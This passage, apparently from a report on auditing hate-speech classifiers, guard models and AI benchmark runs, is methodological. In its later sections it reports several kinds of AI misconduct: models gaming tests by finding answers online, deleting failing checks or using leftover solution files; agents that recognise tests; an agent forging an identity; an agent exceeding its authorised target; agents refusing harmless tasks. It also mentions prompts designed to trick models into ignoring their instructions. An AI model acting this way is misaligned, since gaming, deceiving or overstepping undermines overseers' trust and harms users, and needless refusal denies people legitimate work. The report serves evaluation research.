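Google's service flagged too much harmless text on every dataset. Google may have made it cautious on purpose, for websites where people review what it flags. Most of the other services missed much of the veiled hate. All five wrongly flagged over 40% of the harmless texts in HateXplain, and because they share this error, the dataset's labelling rule may be the cause.

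(OpenAI's figures for ToxiGen don't fit together. With half of the texts hateful, those error rates would mean an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. A miss rate of about 54% would fit. Raw counts would have let readers work out which number is wrong.)

The choice of dataset can make a service look better than it is. Jigsaw's documentation for Perspective reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 to 0.99. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but only 0.83 on ToxiGen, 0.74 on SBIC and 0.70 on HateXplain. Jigsaw's figure was accurate but would have been of little use to a website worried about veiled hate.

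The researchers also compared results for eight groups of people. For each group, they mixed equal numbers of texts about that group and texts drawn from the whole dataset, so that every group had the same background. The services generally did best on texts about women and worse on texts about LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people. On ToxiGen's texts about LGBTQIA+ people, Microsoft's service ranked hateful and harmless texts no better than chance (0.49), while OpenAI's scored 0.86. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong.

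A group's texts may be harder to classify, so a second experiment changed only the word for the group, for example from "gay" to "straight", and compared the two scores. It used 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. Sentences about most minorities scored higher than the sentences they were paired with. The effect was most consistent for LGBTQIA+ people, and the word "gay" alone raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences about Latino people often scored slightly lower than the same sentences about white people. Google's service did badly on texts about Muslims in the first experiment but showed no large bias when only the word changed, so an auditor who ran only one experiment would have reached a different conclusion about Google depending on which one it was.

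The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong classification, and read 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones. Many of the wrongly flagged texts were neutral sentences that only named a group (27% of Microsoft's wrong flags) or described a hateful topic without endorsing it (35% of Google's). Depending on the service, 19% to 28% of the missed texts contained veiled hate, and another 8% to 15% used new or altered names for the target.

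Counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose someone else's hate, made up 6% to 9% of the wrong flags. A website that wants to protect counter-speech instead needs to know what share of all counter-speech the service flags, but the datasets don't separate out counter-speech.

### Tests of one ability at a time

Functional tests measure that share directly. They borrow a method from software engineering, in which each ability has its own small set of items and each set is scored separately. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents 29 such tests for English hate speech, written after interviews with 21 people who worked on online hate at 16 non-governmental organisations. Eighteen tests contain hateful items and eleven contain harmless items that closely resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". One of the eleven consists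 of sentences that quote hate to condemn it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful."

Perspective, tested in December 2020, classified 89.5% of the hateful items correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. The separate tests show where it went wrong:

| Test | Perspective: correct | SiftNinja: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising statements ("[group] are scum") | 98.6% | 10.0% |
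| Hate that quotes nobody but uses a slur | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 3.8% | 96.2% |

SiftNinja, another commercial service, passed far more of the harmless quotations, but mostly because it flagged so little overall. It also missed nine in ten of the dehumanising statements. A classifier's score on harmless items is therefore informative only alongside its score on their hateful counterparts.

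Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, and they recommend using the tests alongside real-world data. The original 3,901 items are also weaker evidence than the same number of independently written items would be, because 3,495 of them came from 460 templates. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. Its total scores therefore don't measure the same mix of abilities as the English ones, and an auditor would have to compare languages test by test.

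*Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied these tests to ChatGPT, using it as a classifier. The tests could also measure wrongful refusal, where a chatbot turns down a harmless request, if the auditor turned each contrast into two requests. For example, the auditor might ask the chatbot to translate a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, then to write a new post that uses the slur as an insult. The chatbot would pass the pair only if it did the first and refused the second. A chatbot that refused everything would get half of the individual requests right but pass none of the pairs.

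This proposal would need some rules that a classifier test does not. The auditor would have to decide in advance whether a translation with the slur removed counts as a refusal, and how many times to try each request. Still, wrongful refusal may be one of the easier things to compare across companies, because few developers would defend a refusal to translate a post against racism, even though their rules on hateful writing differ.

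### The same sentence about 125 groups

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) used templates on a much larger scale, with over 1.3 million sentences. It tested seven systems: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) prompted to judge hate speech. Each of 125 groups appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, some with an added call to action. The test also included positive and neutral sentences.

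The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.97 with Mistral's service and 0.59 with Perspective, and those about "woke people" averaged 0.94 with Mistral's and 0.42 with OpenAI's. Positive sentences about white nationalists scored more than 0.99 with Mistral's service and 0.02 with OpenAI's, apparently because Mistral's scores depend on the group mentioned and OpenAI's on the sentiment.

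These striking gaps are hard to interpret because the companies' scores don't share a scale. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the pattern of verdicts that OpenAI's service flags texts scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags those above about 0.63, so a text scored 0.5 would be flagged only by OpenAI's. For an audit, the share of sentences each system flags would be more useful than its average score, but it wouldn't be enough for the general language models, which applied different cut-offs to different groups. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing certain slurs, even when they had given it a low score.

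The study also has no human labels, so it can show that the systems disagree but not which one is right. The researchers are now comparing the systems with human judgements, according to their employer, the Annenberg School for Communication. Human labels won't settle every case, because the 125 groups include some that many hate-speech rules don't protect, such as anti-vaxxers and animal rights activists. A service that gives insults against them low scores may be applying its own rule correctly.

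### Guard models in English and other languages

Guard models have the same problem, since each developer trains them on its own list of harms. To measure the effect, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations with a single list of 15 harm categories. They ran nine guard models from the LlamaGuard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma families on part of it. As released, the models separated safe from unsafe conversations with 45% to 77% accuracy.

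The researchers then trained eight of the nine on the rest of the benchmark. Accuracy rose to between 87% and 89%, and nearly all the difference between products disappeared. This suggests that a ranking of guards that haven't been trained on the benchmark partly measures how close each developer's rules are to the benchmark's. It doesn't prove that mismatched definitions caused the original gap, because training teaches a model more than definitions.

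The gain also generalised poorly. The four trained guards that the researchers tested scored over 90% on the familiar datasets on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but only between 37% and 66% on two datasets that had been held back. F1 depends on the share of positive examples in a dataset, which may explain part of the fall. The guards had probably also learned patterns specific to their training datasets.

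Outside English the evidence is thinner. *Layer-wise Swapping* compared two guards with human labels on chatbot answers to 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages, and *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports how often they agreed:

| Language | Qwen Guard | Gemma Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

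Qwen Guard scored 70% in Swahili on 50 answers, which gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. Its lead of three answers over Gemma Guard in Swahili may therefore be chance. Its drop from Korean to Swahili is too large to be chance, but the human labellers read Korean translations by GPT-5, and translation errors could account for some of the drop.

*BabelSafe* (2026) compares 11 multilingual guards on its own test set and six others. It highlights a low false positive rate only for guards that catch at least half of the unsafe items, so that a guard cannot look good by flagging almost nothing. For Arabic, *SalamahBench* (2026) used two guards, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard. Both already use the MLCommons harm categories, so their categories did not have to be mapped to each other.

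Reliance on translation is a wider weakness of multilingual tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes PolyGuardPrompts, a popular test, as a mix of human-checked machine translations of an English dataset and some natural multilingual conversations. Items translated from English are unlikely to include insults that exist only in Swahili or Thai.

### Scored against somebody else's rule

In an extreme case, an audit can test a guard against a rule that its developer never wrote. *HINTBench* (2026) covers risks that arise from an AI agent's own behaviour when nobody is attacking it. Three guards built to screen content caught between 0.25% and 10.5% of the unsafe runs. Their developers could fairly object that the guards were never meant for this task, but the results would still matter to a company using one of them to monitor an agent.

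The mismatch with Perspective was subtler and much more common. Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is "likely to make people leave a discussion", which covers a lot of rudeness that isn't hate speech. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers and found that some researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the difference. In one study of tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

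*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models, with Perspective as a baseline, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had labelled each post, and the audit used their labels to separate reclaimed from derogatory uses. No system reliably agreed with these labels, and all of them did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

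Four audits have each converted Perspective's scores into results differently. Röttger and colleagues used its "identity attack" score with a cut-off of 0.5, and Chance and Chang used the same score with a cut-off of 0.7. Fasching and Lelkes treated its toxicity score as a hate-speech score, and the 2025 audit of five services used the highest score among several categories. Differences between the four results may therefore reflect these choices as well as any changes in Perspective.

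**Mapping the categories** onto a common list is the usual remedy, but it is awkward because classifiers' outputs differ in form. *ExpGuard* describes numeric scores from Perspective, category flags from OpenAI and severity levels from Microsoft's Azure. *Aetheria* (2025) counted an Azure severity of 2 or more (out of 0, 2, 4 and 6) as harmful because that cut-off worked best in its trials. *UniGuard* (2026) reduces every guard's labels to "safe" or "unsafe", which makes scores easy to compare but hides which rule the guard applied. Chance and Chang had to count any "unsafe" verdict from LlamaGuard 3 as "derogatory", so if it had flagged a post for sexual content, the mapping would have recorded a misreading of the slur.

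Mapping labels more finely takes more work. Mo and colleagues found that converting the old labels directly introduced mismatches and noise, so they relabelled everything. Three AI models agreed completely on 20,133 conversations, and people had to judge the other 12,327.

**Testing each system against its own policy** is fairer to the company. LlamaGuard 3's hate policy covers content that demeans or dehumanises people, so on a faithful reading, flagging a reclaimed slur would break the developer's own rule. But this method only works where there is a rule to test against. WildGuard doesn't define its relevant category, and its output doesn't name a category. Auditors also can't use the results to rank products, because a company could improve its score by writing a narrower policy.

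**Giving the classifier a written policy** lets an auditor test every system against the same rule, provided the classifiers follow the text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) ran Llama Guard 4 with its usual categories and then with the benchmark's own policy. The area under the curve rose from 0.913 to 0.928 on one test set and went from 0.803 to 0.802 on another. The two policies may have implied the same labels for most items, or the text may have had little influence. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that guards built to accept a custom policy were competitive on its simplest level, but their performance collapsed when rules depended on one another. In Chance and Chang's audit, only the systems with a policy in the prompt responded to new definitions, and their explanations changed more than their verdicts.

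Testers don't always give every classifier the same policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gave ShieldGemma the policy from its developer's paper, and gave GPT-OSS-SafeGuard the labelling standards used for YuFeng-XGuard's own training data. Both choices are defensible, but they meant that the two classifiers applied different rules to the same items.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains image classifiers on one policy and tests them on others. An auditor of text classifiers could do something similar by choosing items whose correct label changes between two policies. A classifier that ignored the policy would give each item the same verdict under both policies, so it would be right exactly half of the time. This check would take little effort to run before trusting any result from a classifier that takes the policy as an input.

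For now, mapping seems adequate where the companies' rules clearly agree, and a shared written policy is worth using with classifiers that pass such a check. Testing a company against its own policy shows whether it does what it promises, which is a separate question.

### When the labellers disagree

All of these error rates treat the stored labels as correct. Agreement among HateCheck's labellers was unusually high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. Röttger and colleagues achieved this partly by leaving out contested material such as jokes, and by dropping 173 items after some labels proved unclear. Removing contested items makes the results easier to interpret, but the error rates then apply only to texts that people find easy to label.

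Other datasets have less reliable labels. When Hartmann and colleagues read the errors in their 2025 audit, they judged that between 2% and 13% of the texts counted as wrongly flagged were hateful, depending on the service, and that 7% to 12% of those counted as missed were not. They were unsure about roughly another 10% to 20%. Subtracting those cases to publish a better score would be a mistake, because the researchers read only the errors, and some of the verdicts counted as correct must also rest on bad labels.

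*HaloGuard 1.0* is more open because it reports both raw and corrected scores. Its developers made the corrections after concluding that an English benchmark had labelled too many harmless items as harmful. Developers who correct a test of their own product have an interest in the outcome. Outside labellers could instead check a random sample of the benchmark's items without seeing the classifier's outputs.

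Labellers often disagree without anyone having made a mistake. The dataset that Chance and Chang used keeps every labeller's answer, so they could use both a single yes or no and the share of labellers who saw a reclaimed use. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts on which all five labellers agreed and 30% of those that split them three to two. If a fifth of the harmless posts are split, the overall false positive rate is 7.6%. An auditor who discards the split posts will report 2% for the same classifier, so it makes sense to publish the error rate at each level of agreement.

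Labels also depend on the question labellers are asked. In that dataset, they had to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. A classifier given only the post lacks this information, and on a real website the assumption would sometimes be false.

A high agreement rate can also hide disagreement about the cases that matter most. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 361 of 400 chatbot answers, or 90%. However, of the 75 answers that at least one judge called unsafe, both called only 36 unsafe. Most of the agreement came from answers that were easy to judge safe. Publishing the number of answers called unsafe by both judges, only the first, only the second, and neither takes one line and prevents this confusion.

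### Live traffic and human review

A labelled dataset is also a poor substitute for a website's traffic for reasons besides prevalence. Most test items are single texts, while the meaning of a comment may depend on the thread, the speaker and the target. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit that short test items couldn't reveal. Fixed test sets also go out of date. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors performed worse on hate speech written by newer language models.

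The classifier may change while the dataset stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, when researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat any of the Perspective tests. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so later auditors can at least run a new classifier on the same texts.

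Human review changes how much harm a classifier's errors do. If moderators check every flagged post, they may dismiss a wrong flag in a few seconds and leave the post online. But they won't see a hateful post that the classifier missed unless a user reports it. A high false positive rate might therefore be tolerable on a website with many moderators and disastrous on one that deletes posts automatically. Moderators may also trust the software too much and confirm its mistakes. To learn how often that happens, an auditor would need the website's records of what the classifier flagged, what the moderators decided and which decisions they reversed on appeal.

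## Benchmark tests of AI models, and the same test run by several evaluators

Testing a chatbot or an AI agent on a benchmark requires many more decisions than testing a moderation classifier. Evaluators decide how to word the task, which tools the model gets, how long it may reason, how many tries it has and who judges the result. Two evaluators using the same benchmark can make all of these decisions differently. National institutes have run joint tests since 2024, partly to find out which decisions affect the results. Some settings that evaluators worry about made little difference, but a wrong file name in one task's instructions caused four failures in ten tries.

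### Building a benchmark run

Two documents guide this work. The first is the NIST draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, whose practices are voluntary (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). The second, which builds on the first, is guidance for outside evaluators that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) completed in July 2026. It follows the order in which an evaluator works. The table lists the main steps and what a fair comparison between models needs at each.

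| Step | The evaluator decides | Hold constant across models |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Which ability or behaviour to measure, and what to leave out | The definition |
| Items | Which questions or tasks to use | The items and their version |
| Prompt | Instructions, examples and answer format | The wording, or the effort spent adapting it |
| Tools and settings | Software tools, memory, randomness, reasoning effort, safety filters | The settings, or the rule for choosing them |
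| Tries | How often the model attempts each item | The number, and how tries combine into one result |
| Grader | The written standard, and who or what applies it | Both, always |
| Score | The formula that turns item results into a headline number | The formula, always |

Where the table offers an alternative, the evaluator may adapt the step to each model. Under the guidance, evaluators should record every change, why they made it and how it affected the results. The guidance doesn't specify how much effort to spend on adapting the test. If one model got a week of prompt tuning and another got an afternoon, the comparison would partly measure that difference in effort.

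An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same items that produce the final score will probably overstate what the model can do. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the items into three separate sets: two to five items for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% to be used only once, for the reported result.

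This protection makes the score less precise. With 200 items and a success rate near 50%, a score based on all the items has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. If the evaluator keeps only 50 items for the final run, the margin is about 14 points. The guidance gives its percentages as a rule of thumb, and the tuning set can be a much smaller share of a large benchmark.

Test settings are easy to record but hard to equalise. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, but answers can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how the company's servers group requests. The same model can also perform differently on two hosting services, since one may compress the model's numbers to save money or accept only shorter inputs. The guidance therefore recommends recording the hosting service, the model version, the version of the test code and the full logs of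 both the model and the grader. It also suggests a small trial run first to check that results roughly match published scores.

### One rule for scoring, another for elicitation

Under the guidance, scoring should always be the same across models, but elicitation may vary with the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know how a particular prompt works on several models should keep it fixed. The prompt may vary when the test measures the most each model can do, because a prompt that confuses a model shows little about that.

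The guidance covers existing automated tests of capability. It leaves out tests of refusal, attacks on safeguards, tests of how an AI model tends to behave, and AI agents, although it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. An auditor who applies it to AILuminate is therefore using guidance written for a different kind of test. I think the scoring rule still applies, but "best performance" means something else in a safety test. An auditor who tries to elicit the most harmful answer is simulating an attacker, and has to say how skilled and persistent that attacker is. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

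### ARC-AGI-3: the same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. That result came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, that put the model's score in the standard set-up at 70.3%.

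The difference lies in the harness, meaning the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains it for the previous version of the model. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and summarises a long history. These are GPT-6 Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort:

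| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, two auditors who chose different effort levels could report 17.5% and 62.7% for the same model, but in the adapted harness the choice hardly matters. Oddly, low effort did worse than none. Perhaps a model with hidden reasoning switched off writes more of its thinking into the notes, which are kept for the next move, but this is a guess.

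Both harnesses satisfy the Network's rule, because the scoring stayed the same and only the elicitation changed. Someone who wants to compare models under identical minimal conditions needs the standard score, while a company that will use the model with OpenAI's memory features needs the adapted one. An auditor looking for dangerous abilities should also prefer the adapted set-up, since anyone with bad intentions could switch on the same features.

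OpenAI argued for adapted set-ups in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that its products use these settings. ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both arguments are sound, since OpenAI is asking how well the model performs as used in its products and ARC Prize is asking how models compare under common settings. But a claim that Sol beats a rival is fair only if the rival also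 ran with the settings its own developer recommends.

Comparing an adapted score with a standard one can exaggerate progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the adapted score of 99.9%, which looks like a jump of 92 percentage points from Sol's official 7.8%. In the standard harness the jump was 55 points, which is still very large. ARC Prize now reports both results for each model, clearly labelled, which seems the right way to resolve the dispute.

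The case also exposes a gap in the Network's distinction. Memory belongs to the construct in the standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the challenge, but to elicitation in the adapted harness, where memory is a tool that helps the model show what it can do. An evaluator can apply the rule that elicitation may vary only after deciding which of these memory is.

### Three joint exercises by national institutes

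The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began with a pilot in October and November 2024. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. NIST acknowledged that some of these benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but the institutes wanted to learn about joint testing. The pilot drew attention to how minor differences in method can affect results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

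The institutes agreed on more in advance for the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full English set had 699 prompts: 400 from AILuminate, 48 from a Japanese safety dataset, and 251 designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin, with slightly different computing set-ups. People from the participating institutes then judged the answers in the languages they knew. An AI judge also assessed the answers.

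By the human judgements, an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Other languages generally did slightly worse than English. But Vij and colleagues also found several ways for results to diverge without any change in the model:

- **Translation.** An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds far more innocent and affected the answer.
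- **Local law.** One prompt treated a T.S. Eliot poem as protected by copyright. The Cantonese reviewers worked in Canada, where the copyright had expired, so the request was no longer harmful.
- **Human judgement.** A model gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection. The French reviewer thought the answer detailed enough to act on, and the English reviewer did not.
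- **The language of the reply.** In one Japanese test, 62% of the outputs were in English, so the test measured Japanese safety only in part.

More than 80% of the differences between English and other languages came from the content of the answers, and the rest came from the reviewers. However, each main result came from a single run, after repeated trial runs in a few languages had looked consistent.

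The exercise was also less independent than its list of participants suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The paper's study of the records found no right for Kenya to do so. Reviewers from several countries who read one institute's outputs can reveal disagreement about grading, but not an error in how that institute ran the model.

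The third exercise, in which the European Commission's AI Office took part, tested AI agents. Its results came out in July 2025, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). One half, led by Singapore, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or leaks of private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report average pass rates of about 46% and 23%. These rates are hard to read as measures of safety, because an agent that refused a harmless task or couldn't operate its tools was marked as failing, just like an agent that did something dangerous. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Two auditors who distinguished "unsafe" from "incompetent" differently would get quite different numbers from the same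 logs.

The other half is the closest thing in these exercises to a controlled experiment on test settings. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). Every task allowed ten tries, and the institutes first ran a common baseline. They then varied one setting at a time:

| Setting | Effect on success |
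|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | The largest effect, with Cybench much harder for both models |
| Temperature | Higher values hurt one model and barely affected the other |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect |
| Doubling the limit on text processed | Almost no effect |

When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents ran Python through the command line, where it was still installed, so the result does not show that tools don't matter. The temperature result has a similar limitation. Seah and colleagues suspect that one model was less sensitive to temperature because two other settings already limited its randomness. An auditor who copied only the temperature from another auditor's report could therefore get a different result without knowing why.

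Repeated tries mattered more. On Intercode, one model solved 49% of the tasks on some tries but not others, and the other model 57%. An evaluator who ran each task once would have recorded many of these as plain successes or failures. Uncertainty fell over the first five tries and then levelled off, so going from five tries to ten added little for these models.

Some failures came from faults in the test setup rather than from the models. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten tries to fail. Both agents failed another task on all ten tries. In the case the researchers examined, the test environment couldn't reach an online file that an ordinary browser could open. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's, though the faults didn't necessarily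 cause those failures. When two auditors report different scores, it makes sense to read the logs of the failed tries before looking for a deeper explanation.

### How often automatic graders are wrong

The second exercise also compared the AI judge's grades with people's. They disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful content. The judge often accepted the warning and missed the harmful content that followed.

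A single disagreement rate doesn't show which way the judge errs. Japan published the full counts for its translations of the 400 AILuminate prompts:

| | Unacceptable answers, according to people | Caught by the judge | Missed by the judge | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 | 41 | 40 | 0 of 319 |
| Second model | 30 | 11 | 19 | 0 of 370 |

The judge agreed with people about acceptability on 90% of the first model's answers and 95% of the second's, but it missed 49% of the first model's unacceptable answers and 63% of the second's. An auditor who relied on it would have reported failure rates of 10.3% and 2.8%, when the human reviewers found 20.3% and 7.5%. The auditor would have ranked the models correctly but reported that the first failed nearly four times as often as the second, when the human reviewers' figures put the ratio below three.

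An auditor needs these counts to correct for grader errors, but the miss rate for the second model is very uncertain because that model gave only 30 unacceptable answers. Japan's rates also wouldn't work for every language. In Kiswahili, the judge sometimes flagged answers that the Kenyan reviewers accepted.

Even these figures may make the judge look more accurate than it is. Reviewers in the second exercise could see the judge's verdicts and the name of the model, which may have pulled them towards agreement. For the third exercise, the organisers kept the verdicts separate from the main labelling sheet. Disagreement then ranged across languages from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. Separating the verdicts explains at most part of the rise in disagreement, because agents' actions are harder to judge than chat answers and the models and tasks had also changed.

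Some of the disagreement was avoidable. The instructions asked the judges to decide whether each task was malicious, which the test designers already knew, and then whether the agent had behaved safely. The judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, so they were bound to misjudge the agent's response. Removing the first question seems an obvious improvement, but France tried this only as a proof of concept.

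Other studies find moderate agreement. In *IndicSafe* (2026), eighteen bilingual reviewers checked GPT-4o's safety verdicts on 3,000 answers, mostly in South Asian languages. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.64, and rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" versus "unsafe", counted as smaller errors. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) hid the model names from its reviewers and shuffled the answers. Its AI judge agreed with people more consistently on "safe" or "unsafe" than on a graded scale. An auditor who needs to measure how severe harms are needs more than two labels, but should expect the severity scores to be less reliable.

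Most of these judges are now old, and newer models may well miss fewer harms, which is a reason to measure the grader again at each audit. In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges. Because people also disagree, I would want at least two people to label that sample without seeing the automatic grades.

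### Items the model has seen, and tests it recognises

A model may do well on a benchmark because the questions or answers were in its training data. This contamination can make a new model score higher than an old one without being better at anything else. Evaluators usually guard against it by keeping test items private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation behind the prize reports top scores only on its semi-private and private tasks to reduce this risk. NIST has a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

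Outsiders can't inspect private test items for mistakes like the misnamed file. The items also become less private with use, because an auditor who tests a model through the company's API sends them to the company's servers. One remedy for this exposure is to replace some of the items regularly while keeping enough old ones to link new results to earlier ones.

A gap between public and private scores can measure contamination only if the designers assigned items to the two sets at random or matched their difficulty in some other way. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, against an official score of 7.8%. Familiarity with the public games could explain the difference, but those games could also be easier.

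**Saturation** happens when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. OpenAI declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated based on the 99.9% score. That is true in the adapted harness, where GPT-6.2 Astra could improve on its predecessor by only a tenth of a point. In the standard harness, the same upgrade raised the score from 62.7% to 70.3%, so the benchmark still measures progress there. Safety tests saturate too, but a harm rate near zero is still worth checking at every audit because it could rise again.

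A model can also score well by cheating. The Network's examples are searching for the answers online, removing the checks that a program fails, and finding solution files left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and using software to scan the logs. Auditors should agree on what counts as cheating before comparing scores, because one may count a downloaded answer as a success and another as a failure.

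**Test recognition** is harder to deal with. If a model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested, the result may not describe its behaviour with real users. Seah and colleagues found at least two English cases for one agent and five for the other in which the agent seemed to realise its surroundings were simulated. In one of them, an agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly". That agent might have refused in real life, in which case the test overstated the danger. Another model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, so an auditor can't assume whether the test overstates or understates the danger.

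Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it. The researchers blamed much of the problem on unrealistic tools, so an auditor could run the same tasks with crude tools and with realistic ones and compare the results. A large difference would cast doubt on the test with crude tools, but a small one wouldn't prove that the model had failed to recognise the tests.

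### Common benchmarks and tests made for one audit

A common benchmark such as AILuminate lets different auditors ask the same questions. Vij and colleagues chose it partly because its design and its standard for acceptable answers were well documented, and it gave the institutes a shared starting point. But developers can prepare for a test they know is coming, and a general set of prompts may miss the risks of a particular product, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot revealing one customer's balance to another.

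A test made for one audit can directly target the risk being audited, with items that no developer has seen. Kenya, for instance, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, including phishing and impersonation. But a new test has no other results to compare with, so if a bank chatbot fails 3% of it, nobody can tell whether that is good or bad. OpenAI reports that in a new test it developed, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. This is a useful comparison between two OpenAI models, but it doesn't show how a rival's model would have done.

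Using both kinds of test seems better than using only one. Each audit could include a common block of items, with everything including the grader kept the same across audits, and a separate block written for the product. Only results from the common block would support a ranking. The auditor could also run one or two widely available models on the product-specific block to give readers some idea of how hard its items are.

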